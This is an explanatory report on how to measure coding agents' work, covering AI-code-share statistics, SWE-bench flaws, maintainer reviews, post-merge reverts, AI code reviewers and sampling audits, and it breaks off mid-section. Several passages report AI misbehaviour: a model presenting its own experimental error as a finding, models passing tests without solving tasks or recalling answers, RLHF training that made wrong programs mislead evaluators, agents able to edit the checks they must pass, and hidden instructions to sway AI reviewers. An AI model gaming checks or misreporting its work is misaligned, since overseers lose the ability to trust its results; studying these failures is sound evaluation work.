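Suppose the average engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. If Claude writes exactly 90% of them, the engineer still writes 450 by hand, 4.5 times as many as before. That seems unlikely for people who now spend much of their time directing and reviewing agents. If they write no more than 100 lines by hand, Claude's share must be about 98% or more, which is also "over 90%". Or the figures for growth in output and Claude's share may count different things, such as changes and lines.

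Neither of Anthropic's figures measures how much more the engineers accomplish. The basic COCOMO formula, which estimates effort from program size, implies that 45 times as much code takes about 54 times as much work. But when agents write the code, effort no longer depends on program size in this way, so line counts are no longer even a rough measure of work. An agent that writes 300 lines where 17 would do also raises both figures. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it benefits if the figures impress people.

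The share of code written by AI doesn't show who did the difficult part either. An engineer might spend a day finding out why an online shop charges customers twice, then ask an agent to write the 17-line fix. All 17 lines would count as AI-written, even though the engineer did most of the work.

The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on how it is defined, as two figures from Google illustrate. In June 2024, engineers Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk wrote on Google's research blog that AI was helping to complete about half of all code characters. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. AI use had probably not fallen by half in those four months. Chandra and Tabachnyk divided the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed, excluding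 pasted text. By that formula, a developer who accepts 600 characters, deletes 500 of them and types 100 has an AI share of 86%, although AI wrote only half of the remaining code.

By October 2026, AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The share of changes that needed no such help, about 12%, is a better measure of how far Google has automated programming than the share of code AI wrote, though it doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

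## Grading coding agents by automated tests

Counts of AI-written code don't show whether the code works. To find that out, AI companies usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source projects.

### From bug report to percentage

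One of the tasks, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses as an example, concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The benchmark turns a report like this into a grade in five steps:

1. The benchmark's creators pick a problem that the project's developers have already fixed, and restore the code to its state before the fix.
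2. The agent gets this old code and the original report, but not the developers' fix or the tests.
3. The agent edits the code and submits its change.
4. The grading program runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. For the Django task, such a test could submit a username with a line break at the end and check that Django refuses it.
5. The program also runs tests that passed before and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

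The agent solves the task only if every test passes. It gets no partial credit for a nearly correct fix and no extra credit for clear code. An agent that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%. If the online shop's double charge were one of the tasks, the 17-line fix and the 300-line fix would each earn one point.

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators expected an experienced engineer who knew the code to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django.

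The score also depends on the software around the model, such as the tools it uses to search and edit files. A custom set of tools raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A company that uses the same model with different tools may get different results.

### Why buyers like the percentage

A finance chief can see that a test score of 80% is better than one of 70% without knowing what a test is. Buyers get the score for free because AI companies publish it when they release a model. Unlike token spend, it measures results. Programmers wrote the tests, so a buyer who can't read code can still make some use of the programmers' expertise.

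Guides for business customers rely heavily on such figures. For example, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI reports 72.6% for its model on a benchmark of computer use, against 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Differences this small can be due to chance. If we treat the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as a random sample of similar work, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so an agent that scores 81% isn't clearly better than one that scores 80%.

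Some buyers want an even simpler figure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of a model's abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a company that chose its coding agent by the overall index would have picked the model that did worse on the software benchmarks.

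### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether changes that pass SWE-bench's tests are good enough to use. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

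Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. An agent whose work was just as good would presumably get about 68% too, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Its changes pass the tests on 60 of them, and the maintainers would merge 24 of those 60. METR counts the 40 that failed the tests as rejected, so the calculation is:

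adjusted score = 24 / 68 ≈ 35%

This agent would score 60% on the tests, 25 points more. Across the five models METR tested, the average difference was about 35 points before adjusting for the reviewers' strictness and about 24 points after. Even with that adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A 95% range would run from about 55% to 81%, which puts the adjusted score in the example between 30% and 44%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The tests still overstate the agent's success throughout this range, by 16 to 30 points.

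METR sorted the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes into three main groups:

- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't correctly solve the reported problem.

The first reason is unsurprising, since the tests don't measure code quality, but the other two are more worrying because the tests are supposed to check that the code works. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

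METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests, so the maintainers weren't just rejecting good changes over small details.

The comparison was unfair to the agents in one important way, because each had a single attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. An agent could probably fix many of the style problems if someone pointed them out. For this reason, METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. Other conditions were generous to the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require, and told them the changes had passed an automated grader.

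The models are also old. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), so the 24-point difference may not apply to current agents. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the difference in speed was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

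Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the nearest equivalent, a benchmark from June 2026. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects and wrote down what a change needed before they would merge it, including good tests, a suitable style and no unrelated edits. Hyrax (2026) reports that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part.

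That figure doesn't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks are much harder than METR's, stronger models have come out since, and the grading uses criteria that maintainers wrote in advance instead of their review of each change. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin.

### When the tests are wrong

METR's maintainers mostly exposed tests that were too lenient, but tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to prevent such rejections. When OpenAI created it in 2024, three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500.

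OpenAI later examined 138 of those 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

One task asked for a change to Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name. An agent that solves the problem with a function by another name fails before the tests check what its code does.

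In another task, the original developers had fixed three problems at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because it didn't examine 362 of the tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% eight months earlier. OpenAI considered the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. But Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it failed only 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82.

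A strong model might do this by studying a project's habits and guessing what the tests require. It might also remember the answer, because the projects are public and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI found that three earlier models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. On a Django task whose tests require an option that the description doesn't ask for, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had added that option. The last few points of a high score may therefore come from remembered answers as much as from skill.

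OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited SWE-bench Pro, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have overly strict tests, or descriptions that are incomplete or misleading. Others have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that unfinished work can pass.

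OpenAI has as much expertise in this area as anyone, and it still recommended a benchmark that it later had to reject. An executive comparing two percentage scores is unlikely to notice a benchmark's faults. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks for such faults. In one round, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little published information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

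Stricter tests catch more bad work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote stronger tests for changes that had already passed a benchmark. The new tests rejected 19.71% of those changes, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

But stricter tests can also reject more correct work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used 619 tasks to examine how well tests written by agents tell correct changes from incorrect ones. The setup that was best at catching incorrect changes accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Buyers should ask how much correct work a set of tests rejects as well as how many incorrect changes it catches, because a test that rejected everything would catch every incorrect change.

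Agents that companies train or select by test results may also learn to pass the tests without doing the task. However, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest models did this far less than the models just before them.

### After the merge

A company could look at what happens to agents' changes in real projects instead of relying on benchmarks. Acceptance alone is weak evidence of quality, because many projects merge these changes with little scrutiny. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was little indication of the code's quality afterwards.

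Two studies from September 2026 therefore followed changes after developers had merged them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that someone had reverted (undone) a change within 90 days. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs to faults in the merged change within 30 days. They checked a sample of these repairs by hand and had an AI model judge the rest. Both studies used public projects and mostly covered the first half of 2025.

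| Who wrote the change | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Repaired within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

The figures for Claude Code come from only 267 and 63 changes. The repair rate for people covers a slightly shorter period, during which the five agents' combined rate was 3.7%.

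Codex ranks best of the five agents by reverts and worst by repairs. Devin has the most reverts, but its repair rate is below the agents' average. Both measures seem to measure how often the code was bad, but a manager would rank the agents very differently depending on which one they used. This may be because developers undo some faulty changes and repair others.

Measurement problems may also contribute. Kraishan searched later changes to the same file for messages that looked like reverts, which could include reverts of somebody else's work. The comparison with people is uneven because at least 45% of the Codex changes came from projects with no human changes in the sample. If those projects were less active, they would have had fewer reverts whoever wrote the code.

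Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing agents with people inside the same projects. The odds that a change needed a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. This is fairly good evidence that agents' changes needed repair more often, but how much more often is uncertain. The agent that made the faulty change also wrote the repair in 69.6% of cases, so the extra faults may have taken less of developers' time than the ratio suggests, although somebody still had to notice them.

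Neither study could assign tasks at random. If developers gave agents the easier work, a fair comparison would be less favorable to the agents. Kraishan also found that agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than people's, and were less likely to contain patterns associated with security flaws (2.9% versus 4.6%). But 90 days is a short time in the life of a program, and the shop's 300-line fix would probably do well on both measures.

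### Graded by hand

Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with its own judgment of models' work. It gave models tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Its staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A model that met all the criteria would score 100%, and Epoch could hand the task over to it.

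In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, since they would have rejected or sent back all of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who didn't know how the experiment worked could easily have believed it.

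In November, Epoch tested the next versions of both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. A buyer who looked only at the index would have seen no reason to prefer either of the top two and might reasonably have chosen the cheaper one.

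This was a small test at one organization. The October round had 11 tasks, and a different set could have changed the 17 points considerably. Much of the work wasn't programming. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones, so the gap between two coding agents with similar test scores might be smaller. Hand grading also depends on how reliable the graders are, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged.

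### What tests are good for

Tests are much cheaper than experts. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 tasks would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. Once somebody has written the tests, a company can run them on every new agent for little more than the cost of computing. The same change will also normally pass or fail the same tests every time.

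Tests can also rank agents correctly when they overstate how much of each agent's work is usable. If maintainers would merge 40% of every agent's passing changes, an agent that passes on more tasks will also produce more usable changes. The ranking can be wrong when agents differ in qualities that the tests don't measure. Suppose agent A passes on 60 tasks and maintainers would merge 40% of those changes, while agent B passes on 64 and they would merge 30%. B scores higher on the tests, but A produces 24 usable changes and B produces about 19.

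METR's data contain examples of both. For each model, METR estimated how long a person would take to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The estimates are rough because most of the tasks were short.

| Model | Task length judged by tests | Task length judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
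| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model ranked first on the tests and in the maintainers' judgment. GPT-5 ranked second on the tests, but the maintainers put it in a tie for last and found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A buyer could have used the tests to identify the best model, but not to choose a second supplier.

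A company can learn more from tests by making its own tasks from bugs its developers have already fixed. These tasks will resemble the work the company wants done, and if the code is private, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Developers would still need to check that each task description asks for everything the tests require.

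## Grading coding agents by human or AI review

Tests check only what somebody thought to test, so a company may also want a person or another AI model to read each change an agent makes. If reviewers could reliably tell good code from bad, a manager who can't read code could rely on their approval and would hardly need proxies. An approval is less reliable the more often reviewers let bad code through.

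### How well programmers judge AI's work

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers want people to review AI-generated assertions instead of whole programs, because assertions are much shorter.

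Each participant saw ten short functions (self-contained pieces of a program), each with an AI-generated assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function's behavior correctly. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when their judgments were right.

One function returns the numbers that two lists share, listing each once. For the lists "1, 1, 2" and "1, 4", the right answer is "1", but the incorrect assertion would pass only if the function returned "1, 1". Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognized it as correct.

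Suppose that 80 of 100 assertions are correct. Reviewers like these would approve about 59 of the correct ones and 10 of the incorrect ones. About 85% of the approved assertions would then be correct, up from 80% before review, but the reviewers would also have rejected about 21 correct ones.

Even accurate plain-language explanations made no significant difference, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that they would help. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required seemed to make participants less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99). Both effects are modest, and the effect on accuracy is barely statistically significant. Still, asking an agent to explain its work to reviewers may make them more confident without improving their reviews.

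Careful checking probably helps. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. When ten more programmers thought aloud during the task, those who rejected an assertion had often worked out a specific input that would break it. Of the 12 judgments that relied at least partly on intuition, 7 were wrong.

These were short exercises in an online survey, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. People who know a project well may do better. In METR's study, the maintainers found reasons to reject about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests, although we don't know how many faults they missed.

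### Training a model to satisfy reviewers

Reviewers' mistakes can become more serious if an AI company trains a model to win their approval. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from the original model and 47.9% of those from the model after training, although the training had barely made the programs more correct.

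For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as an easy substitute for human approval. They based this on a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely even more on the tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem, people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones far less often.

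Later work has weakened the paper's conclusions. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious flaws in the other half of the paper, in which a model answered questions about stories. The model usually saw an extract too short for anyone to work out the answer. With the whole story and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

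The programming half had a milder version of this problem. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the re-examination didn't repeat the programming training or the human evaluations, so nobody has confirmed or refuted the rise to 47.9%. The original result is some evidence that training a model to pass a few simple tests can make its mistakes harder to catch for people who use similar tests, but it is little evidence of how often this happens with current models.

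### Experts, beginners and people who can't program

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of the expertise gap. Researchers would give the same AI-written code, with known faults, to experienced developers, beginners and people who can't program, then compare how much bad code each group accepted.

The closest study is *From Prompting to Verification*, which surveyed 54 people in each of these groups and found no earlier study that had systematically compared them in one design. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The only people who said they never check were non-developers. When something went wrong, less experienced people relied more on asking the AI to try again than on debugging the code themselves. But these habits are self-reported, and someone who always checks may still miss most of the faults.

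Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested the judgment of non-programmers only. Ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-language descriptions of data analyses that an AI had carried out by writing code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, the group caught none of the flaws consistently, and some serious ones went unnoticed.

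Many of these flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. In a second round with 18 new participants, eight of nine noticed when the description set out the AI's method in clear steps, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternatives to each step. Virk and Liu had no expert group, so we can't tell how many of the missed flaws a professional analyst would have caught.

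Research on programmers leaves similar gaps. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners struggle to understand AI-written code, partly because its style is unfamiliar. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not thoroughly examined how expertise affects programmers' willingness to adopt such code. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), Määttä, Arif and colleagues plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals but have no results yet.

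The assertion experiment is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions made people more accurate. But all of their participants could program, so the experiment didn't test the largest gap in skill, between people who can program and people who can't. Being able to read code at all may matter much more than having ten years' experience instead of two.

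### Changes that nobody else reviews

Many pull requests from coding agents are merged with no recorded review, so even a good reviewer has no chance to help. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined agents' pull requests that fairly popular public projects had merged, using two datasets from June and July 2025. Nobody but the author had commented on or reviewed 79% of the pull requests in the first dataset and 49% in the second.

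The 79% mostly reflects one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about three-quarters of the changes in that dataset and 90% of the unreviewed ones. Without Codex, the share falls to roughly 35%. The developers who ran the agents probably also checked some of the changes that had no outside review before submitting them.

Agents' changes got less scrutiny than people's. Among contributors from outside a project, who could not merge their own work, 83% of people's merged changes had an outside review, compared with 64% of agents'. The difference remained after Soualhi and Suleiman adjusted for change size and project popularity.

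These figures are more than a year old, and practice seems to have changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. However, in 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who requested it. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was about 22%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

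Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at changes that edited both the program and the files that control how the project tests and releases it. In samples matched for comparison, 43% and 56% of these changes were merged without outside review. The lack of review matters more here because an agent that can edit the automated checks can make its own change pass them, so passing them isn't independent evidence that the code works.

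### How many faults AI reviewers catch

People can't review everything agents write, so many companies have a second AI model review each change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well this works on 90 changes agents had made to Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct by stricter tests and a check of the labels.

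The reviewers were three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models: Opus, the strongest, and Sonnet and Haiku, which are cheaper. Each model reviewed all 90 changes at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The reviewers had the original bug report and the project's code, and they could write and run tests, but they couldn't see the official fix or use the internet.

| Model | Effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
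|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
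| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

All three models accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. Opus at medium effort rejected only two more wrong changes than Haiku at high effort (29 versus 27) and cost about twelve times as much. No setting rejected more than 55% of the wrong changes.

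The true performance may be better than this, because the stricter tests sometimes demand more than the bug report does. An AI model that checked this afterwards judged that the report didn't require the tested behavior for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Without those 32, Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. The report clearly required the behavior in only six cases, and Opus at high effort accepted just one of them. Six cases are too few to show how good the reviewer really is. (Two of the authors work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI to review changes, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.)

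Results on private code could also differ, because Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong changes for bugs whose fix it recalled in full, compared with 27% for bugs whose fix it recalled only in part. Opus may have compared the changes with the fixes it remembered instead of checking them against the bug reports, or the bugs whose fixes it fully recalled may have been harder to judge.

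### Do AI reviewers favor AI-written code?

An AI reviewer could also be biased toward code that resembles its own. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges were more likely to overrate AI-written code than human-written code. The judges may be biased toward their own style, or mistakes in AI-written code may be harder to see. When the judges wrongly approved a program, the most common reason was a missed bug (37% of cases). In another 32%, they lacked enough information about the surrounding code.

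Superficial cues can mislead them too. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that a claim that the code was correct lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at recognizing incorrect programs by 9 to 12 percentage points in each of five programming languages. In Python, it fell from 63% to 51%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But coding agents often finish with a confident summary of their work, so a company might want to hide that summary from the reviewer, as Shen and colleagues did.

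### The case for ending human review

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that companies should stop requiring people to review most changes and let agents review them instead. The paper presents no new data, and its argument has three premises.

The first premise is that agents can serve every purpose of review at least as well as people, and more cheaply. These purposes are finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. The premise is most convincing for style, which automated tools already check well. For defects, Monperrus points out that agents solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks. But that measures how often agents write changes that pass the tests, and Shen's reviewers accepted many changes that passed the tests but were probably wrong. An agent can write a clear explanation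 of every change, but this spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it. Monperrus acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversations and would need something like pair programming or mentoring to replace them.

The second premise is that having agents write code and people review it won't work in the long run. People approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, and they can't keep up with the volume. The assertion experiment and the shortage of reviewers at companies that adopted agents both support this. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that AI review is good enough to replace it. Even weak human review can be worth keeping if it catches faults that AI review misses.

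The third premise is that human review now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on it, while an AI review costs a few cents. Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 17 are wrong, and Opus reviews them at medium effort. By the figures in the table, it would pass about 78 correct changes and 8 wrong ones. If a developer then spent 20 minutes on each of these 86 changes and caught half of the wrong ones, the review would take about 29 hours, or roughly seven hours for each wrong change caught. That is far too long to spend finding a typo in an internal report, but well worth it to find a bug that charges customers twice.

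Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which the law holds a named person responsible. This makes the proposal more moderate than its title, but somebody still has to decide which changes are risky. For example, the online shop's double charge would arrive as an ordinary bug report, even though its 300-line fix leaves card details in a forgotten file.

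One of the objections Monperrus answers is that an AI reviewer may approve a bad change without any sign of doubt. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent reviewers to agree. In Shen's results, requiring approval from both Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort would have stopped 34 of the 55 wrong changes, compared with 29 for Opus alone. If the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have stopped about 42. Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes than two from the same family.

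Another objection is that an attacker could hide instructions in the code that tell the AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defense against this, and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. The last two objections are that people must judge whether a change suits the system's overall design and must answer for any harm it causes. Monperrus replies that both belong in design documents and in monitoring after release, because reviewers of individual changes rarely discuss them. That describes most reviews fairly, but the reply helps only companies that do this work outside of review.

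### Someone has to judge the reviewer

A manager who can't read code can use an AI reviewer, but then has to judge whether the reviewer is good. This may be easier than judging the code, because a company has to do it once for each reviewer rather than for every change. But the obvious test, counting how often the reviewer's verdicts turn out to be right, works badly.

If 17% of changes are wrong, a program that approves everything is right 83% of the time. The figures in the table imply that Opus at medium effort would be right about 87% of the time and Haiku at medium effort about 73%. A manager who compared only these percentages would see little reason to pay for Opus and would rate Haiku below the program that approves everything. The manager needs to know how many of the wrong changes each reviewer stops, and measuring that requires a set of changes already known to be wrong.

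Building such a collection takes expertise. Shen and colleagues started with tests that other researchers had strengthened, then rechecked all 90 labels and revised 11. They still had doubts about more than half of the code changes they had labeled wrong.

Somebody also has to decide what the reviewer should reject. Shen's instructions let the reviewer reject a change only if it didn't meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. The reviewer could mention security problems and needless complexity, but couldn't reject a change because of them. Under those rules, the 300-line fix could pass even if the reviewer noticed the file of card details.

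In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong. A programmer could read such a comment and decide whether the defect mattered, but a manager who can't understand the comment can rely only on the approval.

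## Grading methods for an overseer who cannot read code

A manager who can't tell whether a particular approval is right can still find out how often approvals are wrong. The manager can pay experts to examine a small sample of changes closely, wait to see what breaks, keep some tests secret from the agent, or have AI critics argue against its work. All of these methods need some expert help, but the experts don't have to read every change.

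| Method | What experts do | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Examine a sample of changes | Draws the sample and counts the flaws |
| Corrected scores | Examine a sample of changes | Combines their verdicts with a cheap score for all changes |
| Delayed outcomes | Trace failures to their causes | Waits, and counts failures and costs |
| Held-out tests | Write two sets of tests | Keeps one set secret and compares the results |
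| AI critics and debate | Check how often the critics are right | Reads the arguments and tries out their claims |

### Random audits

To run an audit, the overseer lists all the changes agents made in a month, picks 100 with a random number generator and gives them to experts. If 2% of all changes have a serious flaw, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The total number of changes hardly matters, so 100 audits are about as informative for 50,000 changes as for 5,000. At an hour each, the 100 audits take one expert two and a half weeks.

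Financial auditors have worked out many of the practical rules for sampling. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, publishes a sampling standard called *AS 2315*. The standard warns that a sample of recorded items can't reveal items that nobody recorded. A sample of pull requests would likewise miss any change that an agent put straight into production. The standard also tells auditors to examine every item that is too important to risk missing in a sample. The online shop could have an expert read all changes to its payment code and sample the rest.

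A larger sample is more likely to be representative, but it doesn't help if the auditor looks at an error without recognizing it, which happens often in code. For the 2021 paper *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines. For 80 participants, the change contained SQL injection, a textbook security flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an input, and 52 found it. For the other 66, the change let employees buy a negative number of vacation days and so receive money, and only 14 noticed. In the same code, 70 of the 146 missed an ordinary bug.

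If auditors recognize a share d of the flaws in the work they audit, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − 0.02d)^100. The last column of the table shows how common flaws could still be, at 95% confidence, if 100 audits found none.

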